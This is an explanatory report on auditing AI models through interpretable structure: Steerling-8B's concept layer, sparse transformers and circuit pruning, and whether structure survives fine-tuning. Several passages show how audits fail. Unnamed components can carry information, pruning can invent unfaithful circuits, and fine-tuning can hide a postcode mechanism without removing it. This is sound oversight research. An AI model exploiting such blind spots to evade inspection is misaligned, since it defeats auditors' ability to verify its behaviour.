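P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − activation at token t), multiplied over the tokens t

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough for a high result, and the label doesn't specify which token should have it. A language model that checked the labelling on new passages rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present.

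### How much the named concepts explain

An auditor would most want to know how much of each prediction runs through named concepts. The closest metric that Madsen and colleagues define is concept contribution:

(|k·W(y)| + |u·W(y)|) / (|k·W(y)| + |u·W(y)| + |ε·W(y)|)

It averages 0.876 after the second training stage, and instruction tuning leaves it at a similar level. But the numerator adds the named and unnamed concepts together. These three invented predictions all have a concept contribution of 0.90:

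| Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 5.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Named concepts account for most of the score in the first case and almost none of it in the second. In the third, the named and unnamed parts largely cancel, and the remainder supplies half of the final score although the metric counts it as a tenth. A figure of 0.876 is therefore compatible with a named share anywhere between zero and 87.6 percent. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the metric to 1.0 without making any more of the prediction readable. Madsen and colleagues tried this and kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

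Another metric, the concept loss, measures how well the activations match the labels. Its value of 0.002 is near the perfect score of zero, but it doesn't show whether the model finds the concepts that are present, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage and these dominate the average. In the check of the labelling, passages had about eight concepts each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also score about 0.002.

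A more informative test measures what each concept does to the output. For a sample of named concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and a language model rated how well they fit the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, although nothing in the main training objective directly ties a concept's vector to particular words. This is evidence that the names fit the concepts' effects on the output. A concept could still promote the right words but become active for the wrong reasons, as in the loan example, and none of the paper's four metrics tests for that kind of leakage.

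People also judged the names, in two rounds. In the first, nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given label, without seeing the label. They named each list and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Across 100 concepts, they gave clearly positive ratings 55 percent of the time and called the words incoherent or noisy 17 percent of the time. Eight annotators then compared possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Guide Labs' labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for the names people had written in the first round. Names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, so the annotators were not approving every plausible name.

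The study shows that a language model can name groups of passages at least as well as these annotators. But the word lists came from labelled training text, and nobody in the study examined Steerling-8B's activations. Even if the labels describe the text very well, they could be poor descriptions of the variables trained on it.

Adding a concept's vector to the model's internal states tests the variable directly. Madsen and colleagues did this late in the first training stage. The text moved towards the chosen concepts more strongly than when they put the concept's name and description in the prompt, but it became less fluent. Less common concepts often failed to respond, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to such additions, which improved the results.

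### Below the concept layer

The concept layer makes up about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. The layers below it are those of an ordinary transformer.

Suppose a bank uses the model on loan applications, and the layer shows that "credit risk" contributed most to a refusal. The lower layers may have activated that concept because of missed payments or because of the postcode, and the layer would show the same result in both cases. The lack of an active concept for neighbourhoods wouldn't clear the model either, because the postcode could have affected the computation several layers earlier. Madsen and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee covers particular questions about contributions to the output, and that they do not claim a person can understand the whole model.

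Steerling-8B does offer the auditor some help with the lower layers. Training hides tokens at random, so the model has learned to handle missing words. An auditor can hide the postcode and compare the scores:

effect of token i = score with token i − score with token i hidden

In a standard model, blanking out a word can produce an input unlike anything in training, so the result may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the word's influence. Hiding a word from Steerling-8B avoids most of that problem. It still has the limits of a swap test, which covers one application at a time and can miss proxies for the postcode.

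For routine use, Madsen and colleagues score all the input tokens with integrated gradients. This method moves each token's vector in small steps from the "hidden" vector to its real value and averages how sensitive the output is along the way. Training covers only the two ends of this path, because a token in training is either hidden or present and never a blend, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one the model was trained on. Hiding tokens directly is therefore the safer test for important questions.

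### Whether a few readable checkpoints are enough

The position paper *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, September 2026) argues that an audit needs more than one concept layer but less than a fully readable model. It proposes models with several checkpoints inside the computation. Each checkpoint must have a meaning that people can understand without a separate tool, and the later computation must depend on it, so that changing its value changes what follows. The computation between checkpoints can remain opaque.

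In one of Yang's examples, an agent handles refund requests. One checkpoint holds the refund amount, which a person or program can inspect and correct before the company pays.

One argument against less structure is that an explanation produced after the answer comes too late to stop a harmful action. A language model's written reasoning also does not reliably reflect its internal computation. A single concept layer shows only one stage of a computation with many steps, so an auditor cannot tell which step went wrong. Yang also cites a theoretical result by Poggio that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a network of simple steps. The argument against more structure is that a fully readable model would have to give up superposition. Each concept would need its own dimension, so the model could store only as many concepts as it has dimensions. A few checkpoints avoid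 this limit because the rest of the network can still use superposition.

The refund example works well because someone can compare the amount with the receipt and the company's policy, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Suppose a loan model has checkpoints for income, debts, the value of the house and the risk of default. An auditor can check the first three against payslips, bank records and a valuation. The auditor has no such document for the risk of default, and a postcode would be most useful to the model in estimating that risk.

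The auditor could rule the postcode out if the risk were computed only from the three earlier checkpoints. Yang's definition requires later steps to depend on the checkpoints but allows them to depend on other things too, as Steerling-8B's output depends on unnamed concepts and a remainder. Even if later steps depended only on the checkpoints, a checkpoint that can take any value between 0 and 1 can leak information, like the income score above.

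Poggio's result shows that some breakdown into simple steps exists, but a trained network may use different steps from the ones people would name, so the gap remains. The argument from superposition explains why full readability is hard to achieve, not whether a few checkpoints can answer a given question. A few checkpoints are enough to check or block a value that the auditor can compare with an outside standard. They can establish that an input has no effect only if they are the only route to the decision and their values are too coarse to carry other information.

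Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that nobody knows how to build such a model at the scale of current language models. It would need a vocabulary of symbols covering every subject. The Cyc project has been working on one since the 1980s and has not completed it. Builders would also have to decide which knowledge to put in exact rules and which to put in a network.

### Transformers with almost no connections

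Sparse weights constrain every layer, including those that a concept layer leaves alone. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the others to zero. They began training with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited the activations, so that about one in four is nonzero at each point in the computation.

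Sparse weights are meant to discourage superposition. In a standard transformer, a neuron can read a little from every dimension of the residual stream without penalty. In a sparse one, each neuron has only a few connections, so spreading a concept over many dimensions would use up connections that the network needs elsewhere. Training therefore favours keeping the concept in one place.

The OpenAI team wrote 20 small tasks to find out how compact the results are. In each task, the model is given some Python code and has to choose which of two tokens comes next, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, the team searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They described the network as a graph whose nodes are single neurons, single entries in an attention head's query, key or value, and the points where a part reads or writes one dimension of the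 residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

The search, called pruning, learns a switch for every node. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. Training adjusts the switches to keep the answers right while using as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

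The circuits were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those the same method found in a standard model with equal loss on the training text. They kept working when the rest of the model was switched off, and the model did badly when only the circuit was switched off. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. However, sparse models need far more computing power than standard models of similar ability.

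### Following a quote to its end

Circuit size is only a stand-in for readability, so the OpenAI researchers also worked through three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each. The simplest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same type of quote that opened it.

In the first MLP layer, two neurons read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string begins. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one:

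| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket and double quote, (" | Positive | Positive |
| Bracket and single quote, (' | Positive | Negative |
| Other tokens in the string | Near zero | Near zero |

Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive value raises the score for a double closing quote, and a negative value raises the score for a single closing quote.

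Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions by changing individual activations and observing the effect. They also counted 41 edges connecting the circuit's key, value and two neurons to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these. The other 32 matter to an auditor because the same parts may do something else on other text. Some nodes, but not all, had the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

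### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far, giving

depth signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far

A second head, two layers later, responds only when the signal is high enough, and then the model predicts two closing brackets.

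An average is a poor way to count, and this suggests when the model will fail. Suppose the second head responds above 0.08:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |

The numbers are invented, but the OpenAI researchers found this failure in the unpruned model. As nested lists grew longer, the signal shrank and the model began to leave out the second bracket. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Standard models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This is some of the best evidence that a readable circuit can be useful, because people used the circuit to predict an error they had not seen and then found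 it.

The bracket circuit is also much more entangled with its surroundings:

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quote | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Recall whether a variable holds a set or a string | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Count brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out |

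A channel here is a single entry in the residual stream or in one of the vectors that a head computes. The bracket explanation leaves out 11 further attention channels and 48 neurons. The researchers also merged some nodes that seemed to do the same thing, which they warn can hide superposition. They think someone could have found the quote circuit by reading the weights alone, but that the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to show where to look.

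An auditor often has no such examples. To find out what influences loan decisions in general, the auditor would need to follow every edge that leads to them. Even the bracket task, a choice between two tokens, involves about 1,500 edges.

### Circuits that pruning invents

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple children's stories and repeated the OpenAI method with some changes. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the standard model, but on the third, only two of the sparse models did.

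Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After phrases such as "when Rita went home", followed by a comma, the circuit had to answer "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 percent right. The real task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. Someone who saw only the nonsense circuit and its accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the made-up rule.

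Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of same-gender sentences, so it must usually have relied on something like the first method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many gave the correct word a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences.

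Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One detected questions in the pruned network, but its activation in the full model did not distinguish questions from statements. One reason is that pruning switches off so many nodes that the remaining signals become small. The network's rescaling step then amplifies them, so a few nodes that contributed little in the full model can determine the answer in the pruned one. When Drori prevented this, the circuits became much larger, but not consistently more faithful.

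As Drori notes, these results are evidence against pruning, not against sparse training. Drori's main experiments also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team held them at their average, which may be more faithful. But the OpenAI paper acknowledges that its tests do not fully establish faithfulness. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most because predictions based on it held in the complete model. An auditor who receives a circuit should ask for the same kind of evidence, on inputs not used in the pruning.

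### Explaining single weights

Pruning starts from a task that someone has chosen. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) instead asked whether people could understand a single weight across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero, ran the model over a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to detect when the weight matters.

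To score a function f, they switched the weight back on only where f returned true. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight and L(f) the loss with the weight restored in those places, then

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the function covers all the places where the weight helps. They also restored the weight everywhere else, which should recover almost nothing. A function passed if recovery was at least 0.75 where it returned true and at most 0.25 elsewhere. It also had to return true at no more than half of all positions, because a function that is always true would recover everything without explaining where the weight helps.

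For one weight in OpenAI's code model, the function returned true at the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only there recovered 100 percent of its effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none. Most functions were not this good, and many failed on new text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function (%) | Passed reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
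| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's standard story model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a small standard model | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights in the MLP layers. When other language models wrote the functions, the rates changed by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. So sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, by a factor of at least six in the two story models. About 99 percent of the weights in the code model are zero and need no explanation. Weights with a large effect on the loss were also easier to explain, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

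The method can reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would omit. One neuron in the code model responds mostly to numbers and could naturally be labeled "detects digits", but its nine incoming weights matter in different cases, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

But 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable explanation. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the functions could test only nearby tokens and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The explanations that passed describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. If a loan model had a weight that mattered only at postcodes, an auditor would know where to start looking. But to conclude that postcodes have no effect, the auditor would also have to account for the unexplained weights, including many whose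 individual effects are tiny but could add up.

### Sparse companions for standard models

Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, does not see building readable models from scratch as its main promise. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need for special pretraining "a downside of our approach", but the team accepted it because it makes the circuits clean. The paper therefore also tries to use a sparse model to explain an existing standard model.

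The researchers trained a sparse model next to a small standard transformer with the same number of layers. Before every attention and MLP step, a pair of simple maps called a bridge translates each model's activations into the other's. The training loss is lower when these translations are accurate and when hybrids, which start the computation in one model and continue it in the other, give the same predictions as the standard model. If this works, the sparse model does roughly the same thing as the standard one at each layer, with fewer connections.

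In one test, the input was a string that began with a double quote. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote, and translated the change across the bridge. The standard model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In another test, they took code ending in "return True" and changed a channel that signals whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" does. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

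Both changes had the effect predicted from the sparse circuits. This shows that the two models share some usable information about quotes and colons, but two edits in a four-layer model cannot establish that they compute their answers the same way. The approach also gives up the main advantage of auditable design, because the auditor reads a second model and has to trust the translation between the two. The OpenAI team suggests training such companion models only on narrow and important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, where the translation would need to hold for far fewer inputs.

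## Whether structure survives training

An audit describes a model as it was when it was examined. If a bank later fine-tunes the model on its customers' data, the findings stay true only if the model keeps the same parts and connections and the parts still compute the same things. How likely this is depends largely on how the builder imposed the structure.

### Three ways to impose structure

A builder can use structure only as a starting point, by setting the weights to a chosen pattern and then training them without constraints. Training can then change the structure's form by adding connections that the original design lacked, and its meaning by changing what the existing parts compute.

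Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × departure from the structure

The number λ sets how heavily a departure is penalized. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the house-price module in a loan model begins to carry information about who lives in the area. If this lowers the prediction error by 0.02 and raises the departure by 0.1, the total loss changes by −0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01, so training keeps the new behavior. A penalty slows the erosion of form or meaning but does not prevent it, and it acts only on the quantity it measures.

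The strictest option is a hard constraint that the builder reapplies at every training step. OpenAI did this with its sparse transformers, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each update. Such a constraint preserves only the structure it fixes, and only while it is applied. OpenAI's rule fixes the number of connections but lets training swap one for another. Similarly, every head in a Transformer Program reads one variable as its key, but fine-tuning could switch a head from income to postcode, and the result would still be a valid program. To preserve the finding that no head reads the postcode, the constraint would have to block that connection. Even then, the meaning can drift, as it did in the modular networks whose "find" modules took over the work of "filter".

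### Training a compiled program

Compiled models are useful for studying drift because researchers know exactly what the model computed before training. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) compiled short programs into a small trainable computer with a memory and a few registers, then trained them to run faster. The weights form a table with one row per line of code. Each row selects an instruction, two registers to read and one to write to.

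They trained with probabilities instead of firm choices, as Friedman and colleagues later did, so a line could be 90 percent "add" and 10 percent "subtract". Training could not change a compiled program that started with complete certainty, because the gradients were close to zero. They therefore started from a copy in which the correct choice was the most likely but others remained possible.

Most of the training data had a regularity that the original program did not exploit. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised extra steps. The table gives the average number of steps for each task, and the share of 100 random starts that produced a correct and faster program.

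| Task | Regularity in the data | Original | Best learned | Best handwritten | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an array entry | Always the same position | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37 |
| Swap two entries | Always the same two positions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| Add 1 to every entry | Fixed length, equal entries | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84 |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | Items stored in order | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19 |
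| Add two numbers | None; the original adds 1 repeatedly | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Sort | Only the start is unsorted | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74 |

Bunel and colleagues describe three degrees of readability after training. If every choice ends up certain, the weights convert line by line into code. If only the jumps between lines remain uncertain, a person can still recover an exact program by writing out the separate cases. If any other operation remains uncertain, nobody can recover a program as efficient as the learned one.

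The learned programs for reading and swapping entries were always fully readable, but they no longer did what the original source code specified. The program for reading an entry had stored the usual position as a constant, so it would return the wrong entry when asked for a different position. An auditor who relied on the original source would miss this, but printing the new code would reveal it.

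The program that adds 1 to every entry also lost its readability. When a write instruction assigns probabilities to several addresses, it changes each of those memory cells a little. The trained program used this as a shortcut and finished in 16 steps, while the researchers' best program needed 34. Its confidence in the answer was 0.9 instead of 1. The probabilities were included only to make training possible, but the learned program depended on them. This happened in only one of the six tasks.

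### Hidden and destroyed abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on transformers in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used Tracr to compile a three-layer model that counts the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count "b" instead. The many zeros in Tracr's weights make training unstable, so they first added random noise too small to affect accuracy.

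In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. A model could then get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper". They also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| Learning rate | Fixed difference in the fine-tuning data | Correct counts of b when the difference holds (%) | Correct counts of b when it does not (%) |
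|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | Always | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | Never | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.01 | Always | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | Never | 1.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.001 | Always | 94.3 | 2.2 |

The models that had always seen the fixed difference learned the shortcut, so they were right on similar data and almost always wrong on other data. Their attention still went to the a's, as in the compiled program. In some of them, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Most of the original program was therefore intact beneath the wrapper.

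Without the fixed difference, the models fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 gave almost the same answers. These answers could not show whether the old program had survived, because the model has only one output, and a model that correctly counts b's will nearly always be wrong about the a's. To find out, Jain and colleagues used reverse fine-tuning, training each model on its original task again at a lower learning rate than before. After fine-tuning at 0.01, a rate of only 0.0001 brought back the ability to count a's, so the ability had only been hidden. After fine-tuning at 0.1, even a rate of 0.001 did not bring it back, because the stronger training had destroyed it.

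Reverse fine-tuning needs a comparison, since a model can also learn to count a's from scratch. A comparison model that had first learned to count a different letter needed a higher learning rate and more steps to learn to count a's. If a model regains an ability much faster than the comparison model learns it, the ability was probably still there.

A second task shows how little accuracy reveals about the algorithm. The compiled model sorts letters in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its third. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank, without any shortcut in the data:

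| Learning rate | Accuracy on the new task (%) | Sorting step in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3 | Distorted |
| 0.01 | 52.6 | Distorted |
| 0.001 | 28.5 | Distorted |
| 0.0001 | 91.1 | Preserved |

At the lowest rate, the model kept the sorting step and changed only which letter it read off, so most of the original source code would still describe it. At the highest rate, it was even more accurate but presumably used another method.

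Jain and colleagues tested whether abilities also survive in less artificial models. They trained an ordinary transformer with 91 million parameters to write children's stories, then fine-tuned it to ignore requests for a plot twist. The share of its stories with twists fell to 12 percent, the same as for a model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56 percent for the fine-tuned model and 31 percent for the other.

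Suppose a bank discovers that its model uses postcodes and fine-tunes it until a test that swaps postcodes finds no effect. The model may still contain the computation that linked postcodes to decisions, masked by what the fine-tuning added, and later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could restore the link. If the model's structure can be printed, an auditor can read it to check whether that computation is still there, but in a standard transformer the auditor would have to look for it with probes or reverse fine-tuning.

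### How well penalties hold

The compression experiment of Lindner and colleagues tested a penalty under nearly ideal conditions. They froze all the weights of a compiled Tracr model and trained only one new matrix, which squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training loss was

output error + Σ (original layer output − compressed layer output)², summed over layers

The second term penalises any departure from the compiled program's intermediate results.

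The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, the researchers could see what had happened to each variable. The three variables the program needs (the input token "x", "is_x" and "frac_prevs") mostly kept their own dimensions, although the first two partly overlapped because they hold nearly the same information. The model dropped the input tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. It stored the position numbers, only one of which is active at a time, in superposition.

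The sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each position a number could take in the sorted order, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single quantity. The penalty on every layer did not prevent this, and changing the balance between the two terms gave similar results. The compressed model may still sort in the same way, but an auditor looking for the separate dimensions would not find them.

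Steerling-8B relies on penalties at a much larger scale. The split into a named part, an unnamed part and a remainder always holds, but only penalties keep the activations in line with the labels and the first two parts separate. Madsen and colleagues measured the results after each of three training stages:

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
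| Dependence between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between names and promoted words, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Three of the four measures stayed level or improved slightly. The fourth, the dependence between the named and unnamed parts, was low for most of pretraining and rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the training schedule, which gradually hid more of the input and replaced more of the true concept labels with the model's own predictions. During mid-training they hid less of the input, and they revised the penalty since the old version would no longer have acted on the remainder. The dependence fell by 19 percent. Instruction tuning then raised it above its pretraining peak of about 2.7, although the revised penalty was still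 on.

An auditor who tests a concept by switching it off can be misled if the unnamed part carries the same information. Suppose the auditor suppresses a concept for neighbourhoods and the loan decision stays the same. The neighbourhood may still have determined the decision through the unnamed part. The rise in concept contribution does not rule this out, because it counts both parts.

Madsen and colleagues are unsure why the dependence rose. They suggest that an assistant's answer may involve quite different concepts from the user's message, whereas neighbouring passages in ordinary text tend to share concepts. Part of the increase may therefore come from the new kind of text rather than from a decline in the structure.

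The conditions were also unusually favourable. Guide Labs had labelled the instruction data with concepts and kept its main interpretability penalties on. A bank that fine-tuned the model on its loan files in the ordinary way would have neither the labels nor the penalties. Training also stopped before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of showing it example answers, so the table cannot show how reinforcement learning would affect the concept layer.

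### Where the structure is stored

Two models can start with the same structure and keep very different amounts of it. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, gave small transformers a chosen attention pattern in two ways. In some models, they set the initial query and key weights so that the heads produced the pattern. In others they stored it in a separate table M, called a mask, which they added to the attention scores:

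attention = softmax(query-key scores + log σ(M))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each entry of the mask M started at 20 if one position could attend to another and at −20 otherwise. For allowed pairs, log σ(M) is almost zero and has almost no effect. For the others it is about −20, which divides their attention by nearly 500 million. Training could change the mask as freely as the other weights, so both methods used the pattern only as a starting point.

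The inputs were lists of 15 numbers, each 1 or −1. After 90 passes through the training data, Ma and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far attention had moved from its starting pattern. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For a head that first attended to one position and now spreads its attention evenly over all 15, it would be ln 15, or about 2.7. The table gives averages over five random starts. The query and key weights have two figures because the researchers tried two ways of setting them.

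| Task | Pattern in query and key weights | Pattern in mask |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two inputs | 2.76 and 2.69 | 0.05 |
| Add up products of three neighbouring inputs | 2.24 and 2.66 | 0.03 |
| Find the majority of three inputs | 2.87 and 2.69 | 0.21 |
| Add up three weighted products of two inputs | 2.73 and 2.67 | 0.01 |

The query and key weights had already lost much of the pattern after ten passes. On the multiplication task, this went along with learning the wrong function. The training data left out every case in which both inputs, x₀ and x₁, were −1. In all the remaining cases,

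x₀ × x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1

so a model could add instead of multiply and still get every training answer right. When both inputs are −1, the product is 1 but the sum gives −3. The models with the pattern in their query and key weights got none of these cases right, and those with a mask got all of them right.

Ma and colleagues explain the difference through gradients. If a position receives attention p and its mask entry is m, a small change in m changes p at the rate

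p × (1 − p) × σ(−m)

σ(−20) is about 0.000000002 for an allowed pair, and p is close to zero for a blocked pair, so gradients hardly affect the mask at the start, although the actual steps also depend on the training algorithm. Bunel and colleagues had blurred their compiled programs to avoid the same effect. The starting values matter, since models whose masks began at 5 and −5 got none of the omitted multiplication cases right.

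A mask that starts at extreme values can thus act much like a hard constraint, but without a guarantee. Ma and colleagues also tested a hard constraint by keeping the mask fixed throughout training. Accuracy on the omitted multiplication cases averaged 80 percent, with a spread consistent with four perfect runs and one complete failure. In the failed run, the mask still blocked the irrelevant inputs, but the network computed the wrong function of the relevant ones.

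Both kinds of mask require the builder to know beforehand which positions should interact. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is much less clear for language than for logic or arithmetic.

### When a model needs a new audit

Any change to the weights can change what a part computes, so no fine-tuned model should simply inherit the results of an earlier audit. But the auditor does not always have to start again. How much work is necessary depends on what the fine-tuning could have altered:

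| Change since the audit | Findings that still hold | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| None to the weights | All, for the same kinds of input | Confirm that the file is identical |
| Fine-tuning with particular connections blocked | Those that follow from the blocked connections alone | Test again what the parts compute |
| Fine-tuning that preserves only the format | None without checking | Compare the old and new listings, then examine the changes and everything that depends on them |
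| Fine-tuning with penalties | None without checking | Measure the labels, the separation of the parts and any side channel again |
| Fine-tuning with the constraints or penalties off | None | Carry out a new audit |

Comparing two listings takes little effort because a program can do it. The comparison would reveal a head that now reads the postcode, or a new connection in a sparse transformer, but not a change in what an unreadable module computes.

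To check whether a model's parts have changed, the auditor can keep a set of inputs from the original audit, run them through both versions of the model and compare the output of every named part. Comparing only the final answers is not enough, because it would have missed the change in the compressed sorting model that the comparison of layers revealed. A difference is not necessarily harmful, since the part may store the same information in another way, but the auditor can use it to decide which parts to examine.

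The auditor should also test the model on cases that break the correlations in the fine-tuning data. One of the letter-counting models was right 98.3 percent of the time when the usual difference held and 0.2 percent when it did not. For a loan model, the auditor could add high-income applicants in poor neighbourhoods and low-income applicants in rich ones. If the model has a side channel, the auditor should check whether more of the prediction passes through it after fine-tuning.

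If the bank says that fine-tuning has removed the use of postcodes, the auditor can test this with reverse fine-tuning. The auditor would briefly train a copy of the bank's model, and a similar model that has never used postcodes, on decisions that depend on postcode. If the copy learns the dependence much faster than the other model, the earlier fine-tuning probably hid the mechanism for using postcodes rather than removing it.

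## What structure costs in capability and compute

A constrained network can do worse than a standard one because no setting of its weights computes the function it needs, or because such a setting exists but training does not find it. Even if it does equally well, it may need much more computing power. The first problem requires looser constraints, which usually make the network harder to read. The second requires only a better training method, and better software or chips may reduce the computing burden.

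### Functions that hard attention cannot compute

Suppose a network has to decide whether more than half of a sequence of digits are 1s. A standard attention head can average all the digits in one step. If five out of nine are 1s, it gets 0.56, and an MLP layer can compare this with 0.5. A head with hard attention, as in a Transformer Program, copies a single digit. With H such heads in each of L layers, the vector at one position can combine the contents of at most

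(1 + H)^L

positions, which is 25 for two layers of four heads. The heads do learn a little about the other positions, because a head that looks for a 1 and finds none reveals that the sequence has no 1s.

Friedman and colleagues cite two proofs that hard attention limits what a network can compute. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that in a long enough sequence of 0s and 1s, fixing a small share of the digits can make a hard-attention network's output depend on only a few of the others. Changing one of the ignored digits then changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but not the output. So no hard-attention network of fixed size can tell odd counts from even ones at every length, and the same is true of checking whether brackets balance. In 2022 Hao, Angluin and Frank proved that heads which average over all matching positions can find the majority digit and check whether one kind of bracket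 balances, while heads that pick a single position cannot do either at every length.

Transformer Programs get round some of this with their counting heads, which add up values from all matching positions. Friedman and colleagues also trained versions without any numerical parts:

| Task | Accuracy with counting (%) | Accuracy without counting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 83.20 |
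| Double histogram | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Most frequent | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Brackets, one kind | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Brackets, two kinds | 99.09 | 99.17 |

Performance fell on the three tasks that depend most on counting but not on the bracket tasks, although the proofs rule out a hard-attention network that checks brackets at every length. These sequences had at most 16 tokens, and a network can handle sequences that short with a collection of special cases. The proofs therefore have little bearing on such small models, but they would matter to a bank that wanted to use a model of this kind to read long documents.

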